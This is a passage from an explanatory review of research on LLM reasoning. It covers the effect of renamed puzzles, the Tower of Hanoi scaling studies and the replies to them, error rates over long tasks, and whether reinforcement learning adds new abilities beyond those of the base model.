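| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

The best conventional planner solved 234 tasks with a limit of 30 minutes each, and the names make no difference to it.

Recognizing the original puzzles doesn't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on the renamed tasks. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently recognized four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure, but never the other four. In those domains, it solved 134 tasks with random strings, compared with 141 with ordinary names. In the recognized domains, the number also fell by seven, from 104 to 97. A stored procedure that works only when the model recognizes the puzzle would have failed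 in the unrecognized domains.

Changing the names still affected Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote much longer chains of thought for the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) recast Blocksworld as a puzzle about graphs and found a similar effect. Gemini 3 Pro still found plans close to the shortest possible, but did somewhat worse than on the familiar version.

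Some models still do worse when a familiar problem is altered. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the terms in Blocksworld a few at a time. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% when every term was new. The model never refused, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. The structure of each problem stayed the same, so the renaming alone caused the drop.

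### Models trained on letter shifts

Nobody outside the company that built a commercial model knows exactly what it saw in training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch on only strings of letters and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. The other moves the first letter to the end. Each problem names the operations to apply, and the model writes the string after each one. For LAMP, replacing the letters and then moving the first one should give YNZC and then NZCY.

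The models got every problem right when the test used the same combinations of operations as the training data. But models trained on three of the four possible pairs (replace–replace, replace–move and move–replace) got only 0.01% of problems right when tested on the fourth, move–move. These models always got the first step right, turning LAMP into AMPL, but almost never reached MPLA.

When the training data contained only replace–move and the test only move–replace, the models got every final answer right but every written step wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model that ignores the new order and writes YNZC as its intermediate step still arrives at NZCY. Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence that the models reproduce patterns and that the written steps don't show real inference.

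Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and they tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Those trained only on problems with a certain number of operations couldn't handle a different number. To test the effect of format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. Insertions did the most harm. Changes to the letters or the operations mattered more than changes to the surrounding words, as one would expect, since deleting a letter from LAMP may change the problem.

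The training data makes the failure on move–move less surprising. In the three pairs the models saw, a replacement always followed a move. A model could therefore learn to replace the letters after every move, without reading the second instruction, and make no mistakes in training. Nothing in the data favoured the intended rule over this one. The models quickly learned the missing combination when examples of it made up just 0.015% of the data for further training. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models depend on similar examples. We would also expect this result if the models had already learned both operations and only needed to see that they could combine them differently.

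The paper supports its argument with a theorem, which says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/(2n))

R_test is the expected loss on the test problems, R_train is the average loss on n training examples, and B is the largest possible loss. Δ is the total variation distance between the two sets of problems, the same measure Højer used for next-token probabilities. If the test problems could never have occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. But the loss can never exceed B, so the theorem is then compatible with anything from perfect answers to complete failure. Δ is 1 both for a kiwi problem with an entirely new name and for an entirely new kind of problem, so the theorem gives the same bound for both, and the support for the argument has to come from the experiments alone.

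Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they varied the size of their models from 62,000 to 3 billion weights. They also fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on their letter problems and saw the same trends. These results partly answer the objection that we can learn little about large language models from very small ones trained on such narrow data.

Fine-tuning a large model on a few letter operations addresses the small models' size better than the narrowness of their training, because the large model learns the same narrow habits. A model trained on much of the web has been exposed to an enormous variety of instructions in many combinations, and it can't predict that text well if it ignores half of each instruction. Even small models can transfer what they learn if their training data require it, as the cellular-automaton experiments showed. Zhao and colleagues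 acknowledge that their artificial setting may miss the richness of natural language, and that they can't measure how far a test question is from a commercial model's training data.

### What a drop can show

Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in the training data, can make altered problems look harder than they are. GSM8K has been public since 2021. If a model memorized some of its answers, its score on the original problems would be too high, and a lower score on new versions would only reflect the loss of that advantage. Contamination would also explain why changing the names did less harm than changing the numbers, since a memorized answer is still right when only the names change. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one possible cause.

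But contamination of the originals can't explain the effect of irrelevant sentences. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on problems with new numbers and 63.1% on problems with irrelevant sentences, even though both sets were new. Contamination can also hide a weakness. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates, so developers may have trained later models on them, deliberately or not. Corrêa and colleagues generated new tasks for this reason, although new tasks from a well-known domain can still resemble old ones.

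A drop in score on altered problems shows that a model's success depends partly on how a problem is worded. The model may still have a general procedure that it fails to use reliably. The score on the altered problems is often more informative than the size of the drop. GPT-4.1 solved none of the tasks with random strings, which gives no sign of a general planning procedure. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231, and it is hard to see how it could have without one.

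People are also sensitive to wording. In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, most people choose the wrong cards when testing a rule about letters and numbers. Many more choose correctly when a rule with the same logical form is about who may drink alcohol. We don't usually conclude from this that people can't reason at all.

To know whether models are unusually fragile, we would need to give people the same altered problems under similar conditions. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a grade-school student who really understood mathematics wouldn't vary so much when only the names change, but they didn't test any students. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people can adapt to changed rules if they have enough time. This is plausible for arithmetic in base 9, where a patient adult can check each carry, but less obvious for Mystery Blocksworld, where a person would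 have to keep track of a dozen meaningless words, probably with pencil and paper.

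## Why do models fail on longer versions of puzzles they can solve?

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, each smaller than the one beneath it. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, the player moves the top two to the spare peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and moves the other two on top of it. The same plan works for any number of disks. Each additional disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks need 2^N − 1 moves. That is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

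*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found that reasoning models which handled the Tower of Hanoi puzzle well with five disks almost never solved it with eight or more. Someone who understands the plan for five disks also understands it for ten, so sceptics often cite the study as proof that reasoning models don't reason.

### Four puzzles

The researchers chose puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules, and a program checked every move.

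| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to the third peg | 2^N − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space, moving only forwards by slides and jumps | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents over a river; no actor may be with another's agent unless her own is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
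| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack, moving only top blocks | Grows roughly in proportion to N |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended reasoning, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens.

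On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as or better than the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models pulled ahead on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought. But near the size where their accuracy collapsed, the chains got shorter, even though the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. The chains shortened most for o3-mini and less for Claude.

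In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the recursive method for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same number of disks. They probably knew this famous method already, so the prompt may have added nothing new, but the result does suggest that they had trouble carrying it out.

The researchers got the same result with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less well known. That experiment is less convincing because the method they supplied was a trial-and-error search that tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends. This search doesn't show which move is right, and carrying it out can take much more work than writing down the solution.

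### One mistake in a thousand

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, regardless of earlier moves, and never corrects a mistake. It completes t moves without an error with probability p^t. At 99.9% accuracy per move, its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi without an error is 77% with eight disks, 36% with ten and about 6 in a quadrillion with fifteen.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this formula for the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p). A model has an even chance of completing 69 steps if it gets 99% of steps right, 693 at 99.9%, and about 6,900 at 99.99%. An improvement that would hardly show on a short test can therefore let a model complete a task ten times as long.

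Random slips explain some of Apple's results. With ten disks, the first error typically came within about 100 moves, a tenth of the way through. Shojaee and colleagues are right that a model which fails so early hasn't run out of room for its answer, but a model that gets 99% of moves right would often slip by then, however long the full solution was. The researchers were also surprised that Claude failed before move 50 with twelve disks after getting past move 100 with ten. That could also be chance, since random slips can come at any point.

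A constant error rate doesn't explain why accuracy fell so suddenly, though. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. Suppose its success rate was 95%. Eight disks take about 8.2 times as many moves as five, so at the same error rate per move, Claude would have solved the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time (0.95^8.2). Its actual success rate was close to zero, so it must have made more errors per move on the longer puzzle.

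Unlucky draws in the random choice of tokens didn't cause the collapse, though some critics blamed them. When Shojaee and colleagues had R1 always pick the most probable token, it failed completely at eight disks, where it had succeeded 18% of the time with random sampling. Even without random sampling, a model can make a mistake whenever the wrong token is the most probable one.

### Objections to the experiment

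The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen's first objection is that the longest solutions didn't fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens. He estimates ten tokens per move, so a twelve-disk solution would take about 41,000 tokens and a thirteen-disk solution about 82,000.

But an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the token limit, and suggests that they avoided writing out such long lists of moves. In a rerun posted on Twitter, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

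Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Apple used a three-person boat for puzzles with more than three pairs, and with six or more pairs, no sequence of crossings works. Apple still gave the models a score of zero on those puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues then removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of actors and agents. Their main result doesn't depend on these puzzles, because the models had already failed with eight disks and mostly failed with three pairs, where their first mistake came as early as the fourth crossing.

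Lawsen's third objection was that a model can show it understands the puzzle without listing every move. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. They nearly always produced a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen didn't run enough trials for firm statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare the test to letting a student use software in an integration exam. They are right that a model could produce the program from a stored template. But the program still shows that the models have learned a method that works for any number of disks, so we can't explain their failure at eight disks by saying they have learned only the solutions to small puzzles.

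### What survived when others repeated the tests

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each size. For the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to give only a few moves per request, starting from the position it had already reached. This avoided long outputs, but the model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more.

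They also had two copies of the model take turns, which made performance worse. The pair began to struggle at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without ever reaching the goal.

The River Crossing results were very different when the researchers used only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple had used for three pairs. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

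The case with 100 pairs is long but simple. One pair can stay in the boat and take the others across one pair at a time, which takes 99 trips over and 98 back. Nobody is without their own agent at any point, so there is nothing to work out after the first round trip. With five pairs and a boat that holds three people, very few sequences work, and the solver has to search for them. The length of a solution therefore doesn't determine how hard the puzzle is for a model.

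Shojaee and colleagues found that their models could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only a few in River Crossing. They suggested that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models hadn't learned the pattern. That may be part of it, but the need to search is a simpler explanation for why five pairs are harder than 100.

*BeyondBench* (2025) shows a small model, Qwen3-4B, failing at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 127 moves. The model made 22 correct moves and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued with illegal moves and, at move 63, wrote that all the disks were on the last peg. The six-disk puzzle takes 63 moves, though the match may be a coincidence. The model seems to have lost track of where the disks were while continuing to write moves that looked right.

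### Adding up numbers from a list

Solving a puzzle requires planning the steps and then carrying them out. Sinha and colleagues tested only the second part. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number, such as "apple" = 12 and "river" = −30. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If the first word is "river" and the second is "apple", the total is −30 after the first turn and −18 after the second. The model doesn't need to plan, and the prompt contains all the numbers it needs.

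Almost all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones in the same family.

The models also became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. When they corrected all the earlier answers, models with more than 200 billion weights were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the models were at that turn. A model trained to continue text plausibly may continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Earlier errors reduced accuracy even in larger models, but not in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer.

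An effect like this could make accuracy fall much faster than p^t predicts, because each mistake makes the next more likely. It can't fully explain Apple's results, since it starts only after a first mistake, which already makes a Hanoi solution wrong. The reasoning models in Apple's study may also have been less prone to it.

In the last experiment, the models received all the words at once and had to give only the final total. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. The table shows how many numbers reasoning models could add up while getting at least 80% of the totals right.

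| Model | Numbers added |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors are independent and the models never correct them, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,800 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. At either rate, a model would score almost perfectly on a short test.

Adding up a list of numbers is in TC0, so a fixed number of layers does not necessarily explain the failure beyond six numbers. Sinha and colleagues note that the task can in theory be done in parallel, and that their results describe current models rather than transformers in general.

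### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of making that many moves without a mistake is effectively zero.

A separate call to the model produced each move. Each prompt contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no other moves from the solution. The model had to give the next move and the resulting position, and a program copied both into the next prompt.

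The program asked for each move at least three times and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion votes, so the chance of any error over a million moves is about 0.1%.

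Voting only works if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two trial runs over 10,000 sample positions, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same position wrong twice. In the full run, it had trouble with a few positions, one of which took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded every answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

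Much of the success was due to the system around the model. People chose the strategy and divided the task into single moves, and a program kept track of the position, discarded suspicious answers and counted votes. The model only had to apply a given rule to a given position and write down the result. But it did do that part itself, since the program only compared the model's answers with one another and had no correct move to check them against.

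The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model can manage a long task by itself, and a few lines of ordinary code would solve the puzzle with far less computation. It is better evidence about why models fail. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. A larger puzzle doesn't make a single move harder if the model is given the strategy and the exact position each time and doesn't have to keep track of a long record.

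Even without voting, GPT-4.1 mini would have a 77% chance of solving eight disks if it got one move in 1,000 wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, failed at eight disks when it worked in stages. The strategy GPT-4.1 mini was given may explain the difference. Apple's models were also given a method, but it was recursive, so they had to remember which part of which smaller puzzle they were in. GPT-4.1 mini could choose each move from the information it was given for that step.

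### From parsing to guessing

In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models a made-up grammar and a string of symbols, and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. For example, if S becomes A B, A becomes "t43" or "t51", and B becomes "t66", the grammar can produce "t43 t66" but not "t66 t43". The test uses 200 random grammars, some with hundreds of rules, and strings of up to 50 symbols.

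A reliable method is to work out which rules can produce each pair of neighbouring symbols, then each stretch of three, and so on up to the whole string. The work grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long takes eight times the work. As with tracking five shuffled cups, a transformer probably can't do this in a single pass once the strings are long enough, but it can if it writes enough intermediate steps.

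The researchers tested eight models and ran those from OpenAI in April and May 2025. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 scored 70.4%, GPT-4.1 mini 63.4% and o4-mini 59.2%. The full GPT-4.1 scored only 53.9%, and three small open-weight models scored slightly below 50%. Many models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all of them fell to about chance on the largest grammars.

Although longer strings called for much more writing, the number of tokens the models wrote peaked early, at around a tenth of the limit, and then fell. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models into attempts to apply the rules and appeals to superficial features. The models often applied the rules on short strings but increasingly guessed on longer ones, for example from the length of the string. One model rejected a string because it lacked a symbol that wasn't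 in the grammar.

Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting". OpenAI doesn't show the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so the researchers couldn't check directly whether these models did the same. They inferred it from the falling number of tokens, which is reasonable because a model that writes less on longer strings is unlikely to be following a method that requires writing more.

They also trained two small Gemma models on strings with the correct answers, which didn't help. They take this as evidence that the models had understood the task but couldn't do it. But the training examples contained answers without any steps, so they taught the models to answer in one pass. The theory gives little reason to expect that to work.

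### Depth, slips and giving up

A lack of depth explains very little of the Tower of Hanoi results. A well-known rule solves the puzzle without recursion: on every odd-numbered move, move the smallest disk one peg further in the same direction, and on every even-numbered move, make the only legal move with another disk. A model that writes down its moves can find any disk by looking up the last move that involved it. Neither the rule nor the lookup requires more layers as the list of moves gets longer.

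Mistakes in carrying out the steps explain more of these failures. Voting helped GPT-4.1 mini, which it wouldn't have done if the model had been unable to apply the strategy, and the running totals show that models make such mistakes even when someone else has done all the planning. The mistakes become more common when a model has to work from a long record, particularly one with errors in it, so they aren't independent events with a fixed probability.

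The shrinking chains of thought suggest that models also fail because they give up. Lawsen considers this a sensible decision not to write out thousands of moves, whereas Petty and colleagues think models abandon a sound method and guess. Both can be right about their own examples. When a model describes the pattern and then states that it will stop, readers can see what it left out, which they can't do when it guesses "yes". Neither kind of giving up explains an illegal move, such as putting disk 5 on disk 3.

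Nothing in the architecture forces a model to stop early, so the tendency probably comes from training. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers gives no credit for a long, careful attempt that ends in a mistake. A model might therefore learn to cut short attempts that are likely to fail, though these experiments didn't test that explanation.

If the failures come from slips and habits, better training should let models solve longer puzzles, and there are signs that it has. GPT-5 added up 18 times as many numbers as Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than DeepSeek-R1, one of the models that collapsed in Apple's study. The accuracy of early 2025 models on long puzzles is therefore a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

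The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of whether models rely on templates. Its solution repeats one procedure, so a model that has stored the procedure and a model that reasons should both succeed at any length, apart from slips. The grammars are a better test because they were new to the models. GPT-4.1 mini correctly worked through a five-symbol string by trying each way of splitting it and applying the rules in the prompt. It can't have copied that answer, but it may well have learned the method from textbooks on parsing.

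## Does reinforcement learning teach new reasoning?

A base model that tries the same hard problem a hundred times may get it right once or twice. After reinforcement learning, it may get it right most of the time. Researchers agree that this happens, but they disagree about whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model can't. If it can't, reinforcement learning has only made the model more reliable at using methods it already had.

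### From attempts to new weights

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, and a program that compares each answer with the known solution marks two attempts correct. Each correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training method, scores each attempt by subtracting this average from its reward. The correct attempts score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, though GRPO usually also divides these scores by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training then changes the model's weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. The model makes new attempts with the new weights, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

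Because the program checks only the final answer, a pointless detour in a correct attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. This tends to even out over many attempts, since the detour also appears in wrong ones.

If all eight attempts are wrong, the average is 0, every score is 0, and the weights don't change. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will need about 1,250 rounds of eight to get its first reward, and one that solves it once in a million attempts will need about 125,000. Training can't reward a solution that the model never samples.

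This restriction is weaker than it sounds, because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Training on problems it sometimes solves can make it more likely to solve harder ones, so a solution that never appears at the start of training may appear later.

### One attempt or a hundred

To look for new abilities, researchers often give a trained model and its base model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so

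pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In a hypothetical test, a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem, while a trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 60% |
| 92 | 60.3% | 60% |
| 100 | 63% | 60% |
| 256 | 92% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at k = 92. It is still useless to someone who wants one answer and can't tell which of the 92 is right. But the trained model can no longer solve 40% of the problems, which the base model could solve given enough attempts. In a real test, p differs from problem to problem, so researchers calculate pass@k for each problem and average the results.

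### Where base models caught up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found crossings like this in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared each of four base models with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The six tests ranged from the school problems of GSM8K to AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students.

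The trained models did better with one attempt (k = 1) on every test, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. One trained model that started almost 30 points ahead still lost its lead. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming and in problems with images.

During reinforcement learning, one model's pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell. On AIME, a base model also solved, at least once, nearly every problem that its trained version solved.

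Lucky guesses could produce such crossings. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, which gives a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1,024 of 64%. To rule this out, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the problems that the models solved least often. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were five of six and four of six, leaving out one ambiguous case. So luck doesn't explain most of the base models' successes on these problems, though the AIME check covers very few. Programming problems are better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by chance.

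Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate chains of thought written by a stronger one, did raise the curve. A 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every k. A network of that size could therefore solve more problems than the base model did, but reinforcement learning had failed to find weights that would do it.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets a limit on what the trained model can do. Taken literally, this is too strong. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so any base model can solve any problem given enough attempts. The researchers acknowledge this and reasonably argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is a realistic number to allow. But the limit then depends on the number chosen, and a model that goes from one success in a million attempts to nine in ten has gained an ability by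 any practical standard.

### Choosing a better method

If training doesn't supply new methods, it must improve how the model uses the old ones. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) examined how. Its tasks were reaching a target by adding and subtracting given numbers (such as making 9 from 1, 2, 3 and 7), working out long sums with brackets, and solving hard competition problems. Another language model sorted most of the written solutions into patterns, such as checking each step as it comes or checking everything at the end. To measure how well a pattern worked, the researchers gave a model the beginning of a solution in that pattern and had it finish the rest.

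After training, the models used the more successful patterns more often, but the success rate within a pattern sometimes hardly changed, most clearly in the task with target numbers. A model can improve a lot just by choosing better patterns more often. If one pattern works 90% of the time and another 30%, a model that uses them equally often solves 60% of the problems. If it learns to use the better pattern 95% of the time, it solves 87%, even though its success rate with each pattern stays the same.

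A later experiment shows what that "sometimes" depends on. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small Qwen model arithmetic on a clock face with 11 hours, with made-up symbols in place of the digits. Half the problems gave a starting number and a list of operations. The other half gave the result and asked for the starting number. For example, if someone adds 3, then 1, and ends at 3, a solver can work backward (3 − 1 = 2, and 2 − 3 is 10 on this clock) or work forward from an unknown x and solve an equation at the end.

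The researchers trained three versions of the model on worked examples with two to five operations. They trained one version only on forward solutions, one only on backward solutions, and one on a mixture. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning, either on problems of the same length or on longer ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new problems with six to nine operations.

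| Methods in the worked examples | Before reinforcement learning | After 2–5 operations | After 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

The version with both methods learned which one suits which problem, mostly within the first 40 steps of training. The other two never learned the method they lacked. This supports Yue and colleagues, but selection can't explain how the backward-only version improved, because it had only one method. Its accuracy on problems that asked for the starting number rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. It had learned to carry out that method reliably on longer problems than before, but only when the training problems were longer too.

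### A few hundred words

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines where in a solution the improvement from reinforcement learning occurs. The training had raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. The researchers ran the base model and the trained model side by side on the same text. The base model generated the solution as usual, except that wherever the two models ranked different next tokens first, the program inserted the trained model's choice.

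The program inserted only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy rose to 18.4%, achieving about nine-tenths of the improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, alone raised its accuracy to 13.2%.

The solutions ran to more than 6,000 tokens, so 4% is around 250 decisions in each, more than the subtitle's "a few decisions" suggests. These decisions were also hard to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before it checked something, but when the researchers made the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Most of the insertions that changed the text were ordinary words.

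The experiment also counts against the simplest account of training, that it makes the base model's most probable answers even more probable. Zhang and colleagues tested this by sampling whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under the base model, so an answer that had been twice as probable as another became 16 times as probable. This helped a little on an easier test and gave no consistent improvement on AIME, although it also left more answers unfinished, which may have lowered the scores.

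With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. The combination of the two solved 67.5%, which is a statistically clear improvement over the trained model, but the improvement over the base model might be due to chance. The trained model's pass@256 therefore understates what it learned. Its choices help with problems that it doesn't solve by itself, probably because training also made its solutions much more alike. Out of 16 solutions to a problem, the base model began almost every one differently, while the trained model had about three different beginnings. Zhang and colleagues say that none of this shows that training created solutions the base model couldn't have produced.

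### Problems the starting model never solved

The best way to look for new abilities is to start from problems that a model fails to solve in as many attempts as it is practical to test. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) did this with puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, an old browser game in which the player sorts robots that carry strips of coloured tape. The model has to write a program that accepts some tapes and rejects others. For example, the program might have to accept every tape containing green, green, red, blue, blue in that order. The researchers invented the programming language, which only has instructions for removing a colour from the front of the tape, adding one at the end, and moving to another instruction.

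A Qwen model with 4 billion weights tried each of the 100 test puzzles 128 times and failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below one in 4,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, for the reason given earlier.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of test tapes it sorted correctly. After about 100 training steps this stopped helping. Almost no program was fully correct, but the model was now close enough to succeed occasionally. They then rewarded only programs that sorted every tape correctly. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs did. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the trained model solved all 100 test puzzles, none of which it had trained on.

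Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit if the puzzles were of the right kind. Practice in recognizing repeated colour patterns led to success on the target puzzles. Practice in reading the colours as binary digits and comparing the result with a number did not, although the two kinds of practice puzzle were about equally hard. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit never produced a fully correct program. Similarly, the small cellular-automaton model described earlier earned credit for each correct cell but never learned to predict four rows ahead.

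Longer training may also help. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL (short for "prolonged reinforcement learning"), a 2025 study, as evidence that training can help a model solve more problems on tasks where its base model does poorly, particularly puzzles with shapes made of letters.

These results don't contradict the crossings that Yue and colleagues found. Their base models could already solve most of the test problems occasionally, so training had plenty of correct attempts to reinforce and put little pressure on the models to find new approaches.

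### Practising combinations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, made the same objection to Yue's conclusion and tested the alternative directly. They invented 25 functions that change a string of letters, for instance by reordering it or removing characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama 3.1 8B first learned each function separately, and after that was given only the functions' names. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on pairs of some of the functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and tested it on combinations of the others.

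A model that practised only single functions got about 90% of them right, but fewer than 25% of combinations of two. If combining functions added no difficulty, we would expect about 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so the model had trouble combining them. After practice on pairs, it got 64% of new pairs right. On combinations of three functions, which it had never practised, its accuracy rose from about 5% to about 30%, and on combinations of four it rose from 1% to 15%.

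The improvement came from more than seeing correct solutions. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs, it got 15% of new pairs right and never more than 2.6% of the combinations of three. One difference is that reinforcement learning makes wrong attempts less probable, while imitation ignores them.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, but only if the model already knew the puzzle's basic steps. One such model, which had practised combining only the string functions, solved 35% of three-step Countdown problems.

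Some studies do not find such transfer. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that practised two mathematical skills separately usually did well on each but failed when a problem needed both. Those models never practised combining skills, so the result agrees with what Yuan and colleagues saw after practice on single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practice on individual skills might not be enough for combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks improved the individual skills.

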